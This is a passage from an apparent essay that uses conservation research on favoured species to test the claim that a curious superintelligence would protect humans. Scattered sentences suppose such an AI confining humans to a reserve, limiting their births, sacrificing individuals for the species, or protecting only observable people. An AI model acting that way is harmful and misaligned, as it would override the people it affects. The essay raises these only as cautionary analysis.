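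The standard error of the estimate, which measures how far chance is likely to have thrown it off, was 0.03. The estimate was six times as large, which would almost never happen by luck if popularity made no difference. Popularity was the only factor with a statistically clear effect. The effect of extinction risk could not be distinguished from zero, and most projects went to species that were near threatened or of least concern. Body size had no clear effect either, but popular animals tend to be large, so Mammola and colleagues think popularity may have masked a weaker effect of size.

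The regression covered only species with at least one project, so it explains why some of them had more projects than others, but not why more than 99.9% of Europe's known invertebrates had none. Geography may account for part of the result. Bears, wolves and lynxes live in many European countries, so more teams have a reason to apply for money and more people probably have a reason to search for them online.

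Even at face value, the effect is modest, since a species needs roughly 40 times as many searches to get twice as many projects. If a keeper spread its efforts as the EU does, humans would gain little from being somewhat more interesting than the alternatives.

### How publicity and donations reinforce each other

Small advantages can grow, though. *Popular interest in vertebrates does not reflect extinction risk* (Davies, Cowley and colleagues, 2018) describes a "flywheel" of conservation. A large charity publicises an appealing animal, and the public responds with donations and political support. The charity spends the money on conservation and uses its influence on governments. Having raised money with that animal, the charity has reason to feature it again in its next campaign. Species left out of the first campaign stay obscure, and nobody has much incentive to pay for their conservation.

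To measure public interest, the researchers looked up Google searches for 36,873 vertebrate species. Only 1,598 had enough searches for Google to report a figure. Of the 100 most-searched species, 57 were mammals and none were amphibians. Among mammals and birds, people searched more for species in greater danger, but this was not true for amphibians or, in general, for reptiles and fish.

Davies and colleagues then compared searches with international aid for 173 endangered and critically endangered vertebrates. Species that people searched for more often were more likely to receive aid, and among the species that received any, those searched for more often tended to receive more. The researchers accept that well-funded conservation could equally make a species famous. Attention and funding may also reinforce each other.

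Searches for an animal are also poor evidence of goodwill towards it, since people search for many reasons, as Davies and colleagues acknowledge. The king mackerel and the European sea bass ranked among the most popular fish, possibly because anglers like to catch them.

Scientists' attention is just as uneven. Ducatez and DeVore (2026), in *Which turtle should I study?*, found 3,441 articles on the green sea turtle, compared with 475 on the less-studied half of all turtle species combined. Extinction risk did not predict how much research a species received. *Too threatened to try* (2026) reports that the most endangered rays and skates get less research than those in moderate danger, unless they are charismatic or easy to reach, and suggests that very rare animals are often too difficult to study. This is a reason to be wary of relying on an agent that wants information, because it may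 stop studying a subject just as the subject becomes scarce.

### Whether being a favourite is enough

Most of the neglected species never interested people much, so the favourites are better evidence of what interest achieves. Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues (2018), in *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals*, identified the favourites from an online survey of 4,522 people, a questionnaire for 224 schoolchildren, the websites of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities, and the covers of Disney and Pixar films. The top ten, in order, were the tiger, lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, grey wolf and gorilla. The list covers 13 species because there are three species of elephant and two of gorilla.

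All of them except the grey wolf were threatened. Several had lost a large part of their numbers within a human generation, during decades when conservation was very active:

| Animal | Decline | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | More than 55% | 20 years |
| African lion | 54% | 30 years |
| Forest elephant, Central Africa | 62% | 2002 to 2011 |
| Savannah elephant | More than 30% | 2007 to 2014 |
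| Giraffe | 38% | 30 years |
| Cheetah | More than 30% | 15 years |
| Polar bear, southern Beaufort Sea | 63% | 2004 to 2010 |

These declines all date from before 2018. The panda was the clearest exception, since its numbers were rising. Savannah elephants have since fared differently from place to place. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2025 that elephants had filled the available habitat in many regions, and that managers had resorted to contraception. A species can thus be disappearing from one place while managers curate it in another by limiting its births.

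Direct killing was one of the main causes of decline. The people who kill lions are mostly not the people who buy toy lions, so affection in one country does little to restrain a poacher or farmer in another. For some species, interest itself drives the killing, because collectors pay more for rare animals.

Many admirers also do not know that the animals are endangered. When Courchamp and colleagues asked 96 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, which of the ten were endangered, about half of the answers were wrong. The researchers hypothesize that people judge how common an animal is by its "virtual population", the animals they see in films, advertisements, toy shops and zoos, and so feel no urgency about saving it. When 42 volunteers in France recorded every such virtual animal they came across for a week, they saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. At that rate, a person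 sees two or three times as many lions in a year as live wild in West Africa.

Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that popular images of a species hide its scarcity, because ignorance has many causes that are hard to separate. Their survey also contains some evidence against the idea. Pandas, tigers and polar bears are also common in popular culture, but most people knew these three were endangered, probably because campaigns had told them. If images do hide scarcity, publicity can evidently correct the mistake. A superintelligence would be unlikely to make this mistake, since it could presumably count the remaining humans.

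Interest may have helped even the species that are declining. Large animals need a lot of land, and without their admirers the tiger and the lion might be extinct by now. Mammola and colleagues point out that a few large carnivores have recovered in Europe with steady funding from LIFE. But Guénard and colleagues found no correlation between the money a species received and whether its population was growing. In Davies and colleagues' data, 73% of the endangered species with high search interest were declining, compared with 71% of those with low interest.

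Such comparisons can mislead, because money may go to the species with the worst prospects. Hospitals spend more per patient in intensive care than in any other ward, and more of those patients die, but that doesn't show that intensive care is worthless. This argument is weaker for conservation, because much of the money goes to species in no danger.

### Flagships that help other species

A *flagship species* is a charismatic species that conservationists use to raise money and support. Critics say this directs money to the places where popular animals live, regardless of what else lives there. Defenders often reply that a flagship can also be an *umbrella species*, meaning that protecting it is expected to protect others in the same habitat. A reserve large enough for tigers, for example, also has room for deer, frogs and beetles. Mammola and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect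 as mixed.

McGowan, Beaumont and colleagues (2020), in *Conservation prioritization can resolve the flagship species conundrum*, found that the loss from using flagships can be small. They took 10,200 squares of land, each 100 kilometres across, and had a computer choose the set that covered the most species, out of 19,616 land and freshwater animals. They then repeated the search, requiring every chosen square to contain at least one of up to 534 potential flagships.

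In one version, the second search chose 47 squares that covered 6,849 species, 89% of the 7,702 covered by the best 47 squares without the requirement. Across eight versions with different rules about which places and flagships were eligible, the flagship plan covered 79% to 89% of the possible maximum. Squares chosen at random covered 39% to 55%.

McGowan and colleagues counted a species as covered if its range touched any chosen square on the map, so their result doesn't show that the species would survive there. They also assumed that each potential flagship could raise money equally well with enough marketing.

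The flagships attracted the money, but the planners chose the squares to protect as many species as possible, giving up a little of that goal to keep donors interested. The Mohamed bin Zayed Species Conservation Fund's *grants awarded* (2025) shows a similar separation in practice between attracting money and allocating it. By October 2025 the fund had given 47% of its $29.4 million to critically endangered species, and amphibians had received more than 8%, although mammals still got the largest share. Musk's argument that a curious superintelligence would look after humans has no separate planner, because curiosity would be the superintelligence's reason for providing resources and would also determine how it used them.

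Donors are less predictable than talk of charisma suggests. Fančovičová, Prokop and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos*, studied real donations at all four of Slovakia's zoos in 2018. Some of the results fit the usual pattern. Sponsors chose 15% of the vertebrates on the zoos' lists but only one of the 71 invertebrates, an emperor scorpion, and mammals attracted the most money.

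Among mammals, however, Fančovičová and colleagues found that species with higher appeal scores in an earlier survey were not significantly more likely to be sponsored. Body mass and evolutionary closeness to humans made no significant difference either, and none of the three was correlated with the amount of money. Nobody sponsored a chimpanzee or an orangutan, while the black swan brought in €8,100, more than the jaguar, lion and tiger together.

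The study is small, and a single generous sponsor can change the totals. The zoos also influenced the results by deciding which animals to advertise. Sponsors of threatened mammals seemed to prefer the more appealing ones, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the sponsors were spending their own money, and their choices among mammals did not follow what other people had said they found appealing.

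### Interest as a cause of protection

Popular species generally receive more money, both in EU projects and in international aid. This would happen if interest caused protection, but there are other possible explanations. Campaigns and television programmes about a protected animal can make it popular. Traits such as a large body, a wide range, or a home in a rich country with many scientists could also produce both popularity and funding.

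Regression deals with this problem only for the factors that researchers include. Mammola and colleagues could compare species of similar size and risk, but their model did not include the size of each animal's range. *Too threatened to try* went further by using a diagram of assumed causes and effects to decide which factors to adjust for. Its conclusion that charisma drives research on rays depends on that diagram being correct.

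Marketing comes close to the most direct test, which would be to change how much interest a species attracts and see what happens to its funding. McGowan and colleagues cite research showing that appealing species raise the most money, but that even the least charismatic can raise funds if a charity promotes them hard enough. This suggests that attention causes people to give, and that attention depends heavily on who promotes the animal as well as on what the animal is like.

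The search data also mix curiosity with sympathy, since Google counts a search the same way whether the person wonders how tigers hunt or worries that they will die out.

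## Chimpanzees, gorillas and pandas under protection

Chimpanzees, mountain gorillas and giant pandas all attract intense human interest, but they have fared differently. Chimpanzees are disappearing from much of Africa. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred animals to more than a thousand, with help from vets and daily protection by guards. Wild pandas have increased in number too, and hundreds more live in captivity, where people manage their breeding.

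Survival is the easiest of the three outcomes to check, because people count the animals. Evidence about welfare is patchier. For wild apes, it comes mainly from records of injury, disease, fighting and stress hormones, which are detailed only for the groups researchers watch closely. Autonomy has no standard measure in animals, but researchers can observe parts of it, such as whether an animal can move to new land, join another group or choose its mate.

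### Chimpanzees

Musk is right that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees, but the species is still declining. In *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025) estimate that there were historically one to two million chimpanzees and that fewer than 460,000 remain. That is a loss of at least 54%, or at least 77% if the historical population was two million. They cite a forecast that numbers will fall by more than half over the next 75 years.

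*Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of the diseases that people pass to great apes, gives a still lower estimate of 172,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. It lists Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo as having lost all of theirs. The estimates differ so much partly because chimpanzees are hard to count in dense forest, so researchers there often count sleeping nests instead.

The trend also varies by place. *Spatio-temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* reports that the population in this part of Tanzania shrank by 2.41% a year over ten years of surveys. At that rate a population halves in about 28 years. Surveys from 2003 to 2013 found no statistically significant decline in the central chimpanzee, one of four subspecies, across its range, but the IUCN Red List's *Pan troglodytes ssp. troglodytes* (2016) describes it as still highly vulnerable to poaching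 and disease. A chimpanzee generation lasts about 25 years, so a population replaces its losses slowly.

Wessling and colleagues name disease, poaching, the pet trade and habitat loss as the main threats. Plantations, small farms, mines, logging and new roads all take land that chimpanzees use. Hardly any of the people responsible want chimpanzees to die out, but a species can decline for a century without anyone intending it. The pet trade even results from human interest, since customers buy chimpanzees because they find them appealing.

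Just 17% of the nearly 53,000 remaining western chimpanzees live inside high-level protected areas, according to the George Wright Society's *In West Africa, chimp numbers considerably higher than previously thought*. The other 44,000 or so live outside them. The protected share may be higher for other subspecies, since the IUCN Red List (2016) assessment of the whole species mentions many populations in protected areas. The assessment still lists the chimpanzee as endangered.

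The future of these areas is also uncertain. Researchers have modelled how climate change, human population growth and land use would affect Africa's great apes by 2050, and the World Economic Forum (2021) reported that the apes would lose 85% of their range in the best case and 94% in the worst. In the best case, half of the lost range would be outside national parks and other protected areas and half inside them, where park boundaries can keep out plantations but not the effects of climate change.

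The western chimpanzee counts especially strongly against the idea that interest brings safety. Scientists have studied its behaviour as intensively as that of almost any wild ape, and it makes up the largest share of chimpanzees in captivity. Yet it is the only critically endangered chimpanzee subspecies, and West Africa has historically received far less conservation money than other parts of the continent. The subspecies has declined despite decades of scientific interest. Research did not cause the decline, which Wessling and colleagues link to rapid changes in land use and a growing human population.

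But fascination has begun to influence policy. Chimpanzee communities have their own traditions, which the young learn from older animals. Researchers have identified more than 40 ways of using tools that are probably cultural. Some western chimpanzees, for example, crack nuts with stones or wooden hammers. Parties to a United Nations treaty on migratory species have approved a joint plan to conserve this nut-cracking culture, and a regional plan for the western chimpanzee treats cultural diversity as worth protecting in its own right. Wessling and colleagues explain that nut-cracking was a good choice partly because it is charismatic enough to attract attention and funding.

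This is probably the closest that conservation comes to Musk's idea, because people are trying to save a population for the interesting things it does. The work is at an early stage, and there is no evidence yet that it has saved any chimpanzees. It does show that an interested keeper might value a community's way of life as well as its members' survival. However, a keeper who valued nut-cracking for its own sake might object if the chimpanzees gave it up.

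Wild chimpanzees keep much of their autonomy. They choose their own mates and travel freely within the forest, and no one manages their births. But people decide how much forest there is, and human pressure has reduced the variety of chimpanzee behaviour. A community can therefore lose some of its traditions even if its members survive.

### Mountain gorillas with guards and vets

Mountain gorillas provide the best measurement of what close attention can do for a wild animal. They live in two forests, one covering about 450 square kilometres of the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other at Bwindi, mostly in Uganda. Poaching and habitat loss had reduced the Virunga population to 254 by 1981.

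In the following years, conservationists gave all the Virunga gorillas ordinary protection, such as patrols and law enforcement, and gave much more to the *habituated* ones. These gorillas had met people so often without harm that they behaved normally when people were near. Researchers had habituated some groups to study them, and park staff had habituated others so that tourists could visit. A team of field staff guarded each habituated group every day during daylight, and vets treated its members for life-threatening illnesses and injuries.

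Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, compared habituated and unhabituated gorillas using records from 1967 to 2008. They corrected for gorillas that moved between the two kinds of group, and for groups that staff habituated during that period. The unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year, while the habituated ones increased by 4.1%.

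Small annual differences add up. If a population of N animals grows at a yearly rate r, its size after t years is N(1 + r)ᵗ. Starting from 100 unhabituated gorillas, 20 years at the recorded rate leaves 100 × 0.993²⁰, or about 87. Starting from 100 habituated gorillas, it gives 100 × 1.041²⁰, or about 223. Robbins and colleagues also estimated how fast the habituated groups would have grown under different conditions:

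| Gorillas | Growth per year | 100 animals after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unhabituated | −0.7% | 87 |
| Habituated, if every animal that vets treated had died | 2.2% | 155 |
| Habituated, as recorded | 4.1% | 223 |
| Habituated, if people had killed none of them | 4.6% | 246 |

Growth in the two sets of gorillas differs by 4.8 percentage points. Without veterinary care, growth in the habituated groups might have been 1.9 points lower, which is 40% of the gap. This is an upper limit, since some of the 112 treated cases would probably have recovered anyway. In a second model, veterinary care had about half as large an effect if only half of the treated animals would otherwise have died. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap mainly to better protection from poachers, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not measure it.

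The groups were not chosen for habituation at random. Staff may have picked groups that were easier to reach or lived in better places, and those groups might have grown faster even without habituation. Robbins and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Among habituated groups, neither food supply nor group size significantly affected how well females reproduced, and chance alone could explain only a small part of the difference. The habituated gorillas also did better in all five intervals between censuses.

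Location may still matter. *Dietary Variability Among Mountain Gorilla Groups Across Volcanoes National Park, Rwanda* gives other reasons why gorillas in the east of the park have increased more slowly. They may travel farther to find food, and they spend energy climbing trees for vines. Living at low density may also slow a population's growth if gorillas benefit from having others nearby. But later censuses agree with the main result. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* (Petrželková, Samaš and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers attribute almost all of the Virunga population's growth to the habituated groups.

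Protecting the gorillas was very expensive. The Virunga parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. That comes to at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas. Charities and tourism paid for most of this work. In 2008 nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorilla groups in Rwanda and brought the park service about $8 million.

Human interest clearly helped the gorillas. Tourists paid to see them, and the money funded guards who kept them alive. Robbins and colleagues also credit tourism with limiting the killing of gorillas during the region's wars, because all sides knew what the animals were worth. Tourists wanted to see living gorillas in their own forest, so a film or a stuffed specimen was no substitute. A superintelligence that was content with records would not have this reason to protect humans.

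The habituated gorillas grew in number, and their welfare also improved. Vets treated 42 for wounds from snares, which poachers usually set for antelope, and all but one survived. Of another 42 treated for respiratory disease, 36 recovered. But people killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study, 12% of all recorded deaths. Militias shot 15 of them, and others died when villagers or poachers tried to capture young gorillas or stop crop raiding.

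Human attention also put gorillas at risk. They can catch human diseases, and in thick vegetation visitors could not always stay the required seven metres away. Sixteen habituated gorillas died of respiratory disease, though no one knows whether people infected them. Robbins and colleagues add that intensive care could change natural behaviour and help less healthy animals survive and breed. They recommend leaving some groups unhabituated.

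### Crowding in a forest that cannot grow

The Virunga gorillas have multiplied without gaining any forest. Farmers cleared much of the lower forest in the 1950s and 1960s, and a stone wall now marks the edge of the Rwandan park. According to *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* (Eckardt, Stoinski and colleagues, 2019), up to 1,000 people per square kilometre live on the other side.

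For years, the gorillas around the Karisoke research centre in Rwanda lived in three stable groups, the largest of which reached 65 animals. From 2006, younger males challenged the ageing leaders and the groups began to split. The number of groups tripled within a few years, but they spread only slowly into neighbouring forest, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Carrying Capacity of the Virunga Massif for Mountain Gorillas*.

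The new groups met often and fought. Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues (2020), in *Violent encounters between social units*, analysed 50 years of records from this part of the population. They found that after the density of groups jumped in 2007, violent encounters became three times as frequent, infanticide rose fivefold and seven adult males died in fights. The population's growth rate halved between 2000 and 2017, and infanticide accounted for 57% of the fall.

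Researchers had watched mountain gorillas for decades before they recorded a whole group, including females and young animals, attacking an outside male. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) describes three such attacks. In 2010, a group of 42 bit, kicked and dragged a lone male for 18 minutes. Staff later found a body with matching injuries and identified it as a 19-year-old male who had left another group.

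Protection is probably only part of the explanation. Male gorillas killed infants long before the population recovered, and the group attacks came after about a quarter of the population had come to live in large groups with at least three adult males. Rosenbaum and colleagues say that no one has satisfactorily explained this change. Hunger is an unlikely cause, because the gorillas eat many common plants and face little competition for food.

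The effects on welfare went beyond the deaths. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* (Eckardt, Stoinski and colleagues, 2016) found that stress hormones in droppings rose after encounters between groups. In one encounter, a lone male bit off an infant's finger. The 2019 study of 115 gorillas by Eckardt and colleagues found higher background levels of these hormones when a group had less land to itself. Petrželková and colleagues found heavier intestinal worm infections where gorillas lived at higher densities, but habituation made little difference.

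The groups have since been spreading out. Morrison, a gorilla researcher quoted by Mongabay (2022), warned that they may soon run out of room. According to Morrison, higher death rates and slower breeding could then become normal unless people expand the habitat. Work to enlarge the protected area was already under way.

Anyone who protects a growing population on a fixed area of land has to provide more land, restrict births or accept the effects of crowding. People have so far let mountain gorillas choose their own mates, and females can move between groups, so the gorillas have more autonomy than almost any captive animal. But they cannot decide to extend the forest. A superintelligence that gave humans a reserve and left them alone inside it would eventually have to choose among the same three options, unless humans kept their own numbers down.

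Mountain gorilla numbers are still rising. The usual global figure of 1,063 combines a count made in the Virungas in 2015 and 2016 with a 2018 survey estimate of 459 for Bwindi and neighbouring Sarambwe. IGCP (2025), a gorilla conservation programme, describes the 2018 survey. A new survey of Bwindi and Sarambwe began in 2025. A Ugandan wildlife official said in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) that preliminary data show further growth, but the final results had not come out by October 2026.

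Gorilla population growth is harder to establish in Bwindi than in the Virungas. According to an article in The Conversation, each full sweep of the Bwindi forest missed more than half of the groups and solitary animals, so a higher count may only reflect a better search. In the Virungas, staff see most of the gorillas every day.

In August 2026 the IUCN published its first assessment of how far eastern gorillas have recovered. Mountain gorillas scored 25%, where 100% would mean healthy populations throughout their historical range, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). They have been recovering for more than 40 years but still depend on people's willingness to pay for their protection. The assessors warned that the gains could quickly disappear without continued protection.

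### The other gorillas

Most gorillas have never had this treatment. Grauer's gorilla, the mountain gorilla's closest relative, lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. It is the largest ape in the world, but one expert told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that it had tended to be "the neglected ape in Africa". About 16,900 were alive in the mid-1990s. Senckenberg's report gives a current population of fewer than 7,000, a fall of roughly 60% in about 20 years, and a recovery score of 15%.

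Grauer's gorillas still outnumber mountain gorillas by several to one, but the IUCN considers them at greater risk, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*. Guards can make a small population safer than a larger one that lacks them.

Besides attracting less interest than mountain gorillas, Grauer's gorillas face mining, farming and armed conflict over a much larger area, so guarding each group would be far harder. Mountain gorillas lived through wars too, but in a compact forest with a tourist industry that many people wanted to keep. In a few places, including the community-run Oku reserve, populations of Grauer's gorillas have remained fairly stable for two decades despite the fighting. This suggests that protection can work for them without the mountain gorilla's fame.

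Western gorillas live in the forests of Central Africa. *Human-Borne Pathogens* reports that their numbers have fallen by more than 80% in 20 years. Ebola was especially destructive at Lokoué Bai, a forest clearing in the Republic of Congo. The gorilla population there was still 85% below its earlier level after ten years of growing by 3.5% a year, according to *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai*. At that rate, a full recovery would take about another 55 years.

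Many people who love gorillas probably could not tell these animals apart. Their affection may extend to all gorillas, but guards and vets mainly reached the ones tourists could visit. An AI interested in humanity might likewise protect the people easiest to observe and do little for anyone else.

### The dispute over panda breeding

Captive apes rarely return to the wild. In September 2026, Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth after historic return* (2026) announced that a Grauer's gorilla had given birth after conservationists moved her from a sanctuary to a wild population. Giant pandas have a much larger captive population, and the people who started it promised that some of the pandas' descendants would eventually live in the wild.

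Foreign zoos rent pandas from China for up to $1.1 million a year per pair. The zoos breed the animals, and the rent is supposed to pay for conservation. In October 2024 the New York Times published an investigation of this programme, based on more than 10,000 pages of documents. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran a shortened version titled *The panda factories*.

Pandas seldom mate readily in captivity, so scientists collected semen by putting electrified probes into the rectums of anaesthetised males, and then inseminated females. According to the documents, artificial breeding killed at least one panda, burned another's rectum and injured others. Some pandas were partly awake during painful procedures. After Chinese scientists used a dangerously high voltage on a male named Ping Ping, he had bloody stools and no appetite for months, according to an American scientist's journal. Breeders in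 China inseminated some females up to six times in five days.

The New York Times also found that people had taken more pandas from the wild since 1995 than they had released. Forestry workers said they collected injured or abandoned animals, but many of these were then put into the breeding programme. No cub born in an American or European zoo has ever been released into the wild, and neither have any of its offspring.

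Public interest helped cause the injuries. Visitors wanted to see cubs, so zoos wanted pairs that would breed, and Chinese breeders received a cash bonus for every cub. The captive population grew from 126 at the turn of the century to more than 700. Kati Loeffler, a vet who worked at the breeding centre in Chengdu, came to believe that her job was to turn the pandas' well-being into financial gain.

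According to the investigation, the scientists did not intend to harm the animals and believed they were saving the species. This motive can endanger individuals, because a person who cares most about a species may accept the suffering of some of its members. An AI that wanted humanity to continue might reason the same way about individual humans.

Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Global breeding programme benefits wild panda conservation*, replied in a scientific journal in 2025. They accept that the investigation revealed some neglected problems, but argue that it misrepresented the programme by presenting practices from more than two decades ago as current. They also give figures for the benefits:

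- The wild population rose from 1,114 in the 1980s to 1,864 in the 2010s.
- Protected areas for pandas grew from 1,460 square kilometres in the 1960s to 33,562 today, and cover 85% of panda habitat.
- Captive pandas live for 25 to 30 years on average, compared with 15 to 20 in the wild.
- About 70% of captive births now result from natural mating.

Four of the eight people who signed the reply work for institutions in the programme: two at China's national panda centre, one at the Chengdu breeding base and one at the Smithsonian's National Zoo in Washington. They declared no competing interests. They have a reason to defend the programme, and outsiders would have difficulty checking some of their claims. This does not make the figures wrong, and people inside a programme often know it best.

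The count of wild pandas comes from surveys led by the Chinese government. If the count is right, the population grew by about 2% a year between the 1988 and 2014 surveys. The New York Times reported that the count is widely regarded as flawed and politicised, and the reply does not address this criticism. However, the IUCN found the evidence of recovery strong enough to move the panda from endangered to vulnerable in 2016.

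Even if the full rise of 750 in the wild count is real, captive breeding added very few of those pandas. People had released only 12 captive-born pandas by the time of the reply, out of a captive population that now stands at 757. Habitat protection probably did far more, and China spends about $255 million a year on it, nearly ten times what the breeding programme contributes. Yang and colleagues argue that the pandas in foreign zoos also strengthened the government's commitment to saving wild ones. That is plausible, but no one knows how much China would have spent otherwise.

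Nine of the 12 released pandas survived, which Yang and colleagues describe as a relatively high rate. The New York Times counted another six that died in training before release. Counting those six, only half of the 18 pandas survived. The first panda released died in 2006, and results improved after 2012, when mothers began to raise cubs in semi-wild conditions before release.

The two accounts disagree less about welfare than they seem to. The investigation itself found that the riskiest techniques were used in the programme's early years. But a panda in Japan died during semen collection in 2010, and until recently Chinese centres separated cubs from their mothers so that the females would come back into heat sooner. Yang and colleagues say that strict rules now limit discomfort and that enclosures have become larger and more natural. Captive pandas' longer lives are also a benefit and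 show that they are safer and get better medical care, but a long life can still include pain or boredom.

Captive pandas that mate naturally are not necessarily free to choose their partners, because zoos follow breeding recommendations intended to keep the captive population genetically diverse. In a newer method, staff release captive females into natural habitat during the breeding season to mate with wild males, then bring them back to give birth. Yang and colleagues report 12 offspring from this method. The females avoid artificial insemination and spend some time in the forest, but people still decide when they leave and return.

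Captive pandas are therefore a clear case of curation. The captive total and the latest wild count imply that about three in ten pandas live under human management. The captive population is secure, as breeders have not relied on wild-caught animals since the early 2000s, and defenders call it insurance against extinction. That insurance protects the species, but most of the pandas that provide it spend their whole lives in captivity.

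### Animals that shared the pandas' reserves

Wild pandas need large forests, so conservationists have treated the panda as an umbrella species. Sheng Li of Peking University and his colleagues tested whether panda reserves also protected large predators. They compared surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s with images from almost 8,000 camera traps set between 2008 and 2018, according to *Leopards, wolves vanishing from panda conservation areas*, an AFP report in the Bangkok Post.

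Since the 1960s, leopards had disappeared from 81% of their former range in the protected areas, wolves from 77%, snow leopards from 38% and dholes (Asian wild dogs) from 95%, according to Peking University's *Retreat of large carnivores in the giant panda distribution range* (2020). Poaching, logging and disease threatened these predators.

Reserve size helps explain why pandas did better than the large predators. A panda uses up to 13 square kilometres, while each predator can roam over more than 100. A typical reserve covers 300 to 400 square kilometres. If ranges did not overlap, 400 square kilometres would hold about 30 pandas but no more than four leopards, too few to sustain a population.

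Li cautioned against concluding that the panda had failed as an umbrella species. He told AFP that panda reserves had sheltered many other species well, including small carnivores, pheasants and songbirds. The comparison over time also cannot show whether leopards would have declined as much or more without the reserves. Li hoped a new national park linking the reserves would give the predators enough space to return.

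Protecting gorillas may also protect chimpanzees in Bwindi, a park famous for its gorillas. The Uganda Wildlife Authority's *Census Confirms 426 Chimpanzees in Bwindi Impenetrable National Park* (2026) reports an estimated 426 chimpanzees spread widely across the park. A single count cannot show whether protecting gorillas helped the chimpanzees, but the same forest supports both.

Humans might survive in a similar way if a superintelligence were more interested in something else on Earth, such as the forests or oceans, but only if whatever it favoured needed much the same conditions as humans do. A planet kept for its wildlife might have room for a few million people living simply, but not for the farms and cities that support eight billion.

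## Health, behaviour and choice in captivity

Zoos keep animals partly because people want to see them. Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management*, for example, lists attractiveness to visitors among the zoo's criteria for choosing species, along with conservation and education. The animals get food, shelter, medical care and safety from predators. Most of the mammal species that researchers have compared live longer in zoos than in the wild. But elephants have died much younger in zoos, and some bears and cats spend hours a day walking the same short route.

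### How researchers measure welfare

Survival is the easiest sign of welfare to check, because zoos record births and deaths. Long-term stress and bad diets also tend to shorten lives. But a long life can be dull or painful, and some things that lengthen life don't make it more enjoyable. The Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* describes research on 117 species in zoos and aquariums, combined with 71 earlier studies. Hormonal contraception and surgical sterilisation raised life expectancy by 10% on average, because breeding takes energy that the body could otherwise use to maintain itself.

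*Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* compares 305 penguins in zoos with 1,895 in the wild. Median survival was nearly 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. The zoo birds lived longer because they were safe from predators and starvation at sea, but chemical marks on their DNA, which change with age, suggested that they were ageing faster.

A second measure is the level of stress hormones such as cortisol, which researchers can find in blood, urine or droppings. Animals release cortisol when they are frightened, but also when they exercise or mate, so a high reading does not always mean distress. Levels also change with the time of day and the season. Gandia, in *Incorporating circadian and circannual rhythms into welfare assessments*, argues that assessments should cover an animal's full daily and yearly cycles.

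The third measure is *stereotypy*, repetitive behaviour with no apparent function. Carnivores usually pace, and elephants often sway. Researchers record the share of observed time an animal spends doing this. A stereotypy is a sign of poor welfare, but it can outlast the conditions that caused it, because the habit is hard to break without drugs such as Prozac. A bear that paces in a good enclosure may have picked up the habit in a bad one. The measure also misses animals that respond to poor conditions by becoming inactive.

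### Elephants in zoos, parks and logging camps

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants that had lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with two populations in countries where elephants live naturally. The African comparison group was 1,089 females in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, and the Asian group was 2,905 females that worked for the state timber company in Burma.

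The researchers estimated median lifespan, the age by which half of the animals have died, leaving out stillbirths and premature births:

| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, in Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years |
| African, in Amboseli, without deaths that people caused | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity and working in Burma | 41.7 years |

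The most striking comparison, a median lifespan of 16.9 years in zoos against 56 in Amboseli, excludes the Amboseli elephants that people killed. Excluding them is right for judging how zoo life affects an elephant's health. For judging where an elephant is safer overall, the better Amboseli figure is 35.9 years, which includes those deaths and is still more than twice the zoo figure. The zoo medians are also imprecise. The range of likely values for Asian elephants born in zoos is 17.7 to 34 years, and the data give no upper limit for African ones.

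Young African elephants in zoos died at about the same rate as those in Amboseli, but adults died faster. Adult survival in zoos improved over the period, but in 2005 the risk of death was still 2.8 times that of Amboseli females, excluding deaths caused by people. Clubb and colleagues found no clear improvement for Asian elephants in zoos. Their first pregnancies had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to the age of one, compared with 83% in the timber camps.

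Some of the harm seems to happen very early. Asian elephants born in zoos died younger as adults than those imported from the wild, which had usually arrived at the age of three or four. Both groups lived in the same zoos as adults, so Clubb and colleagues suspect that something before birth or in early infancy put the zoo-born animals at risk. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo also raised its risk of death for four years. The researchers considered stress and obesity the likely causes of the shorter lives.

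The timber elephants were captives put to work hauling logs. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that their death rate at the age of four, when handlers tamed them, was 55% higher for males and 66% higher for females than the year before. Wild elephants in Amboseli showed no such jump. Even so, the timber elephants, kept for their labour, outlived those that zoos kept for people to look at. The reason for keeping them may not explain this, since the timber elephants also had more exercise and a climate that suited them. But the interest of zoo visitors did not make up for whatever the zoos lacked.

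### Carnivores that pace

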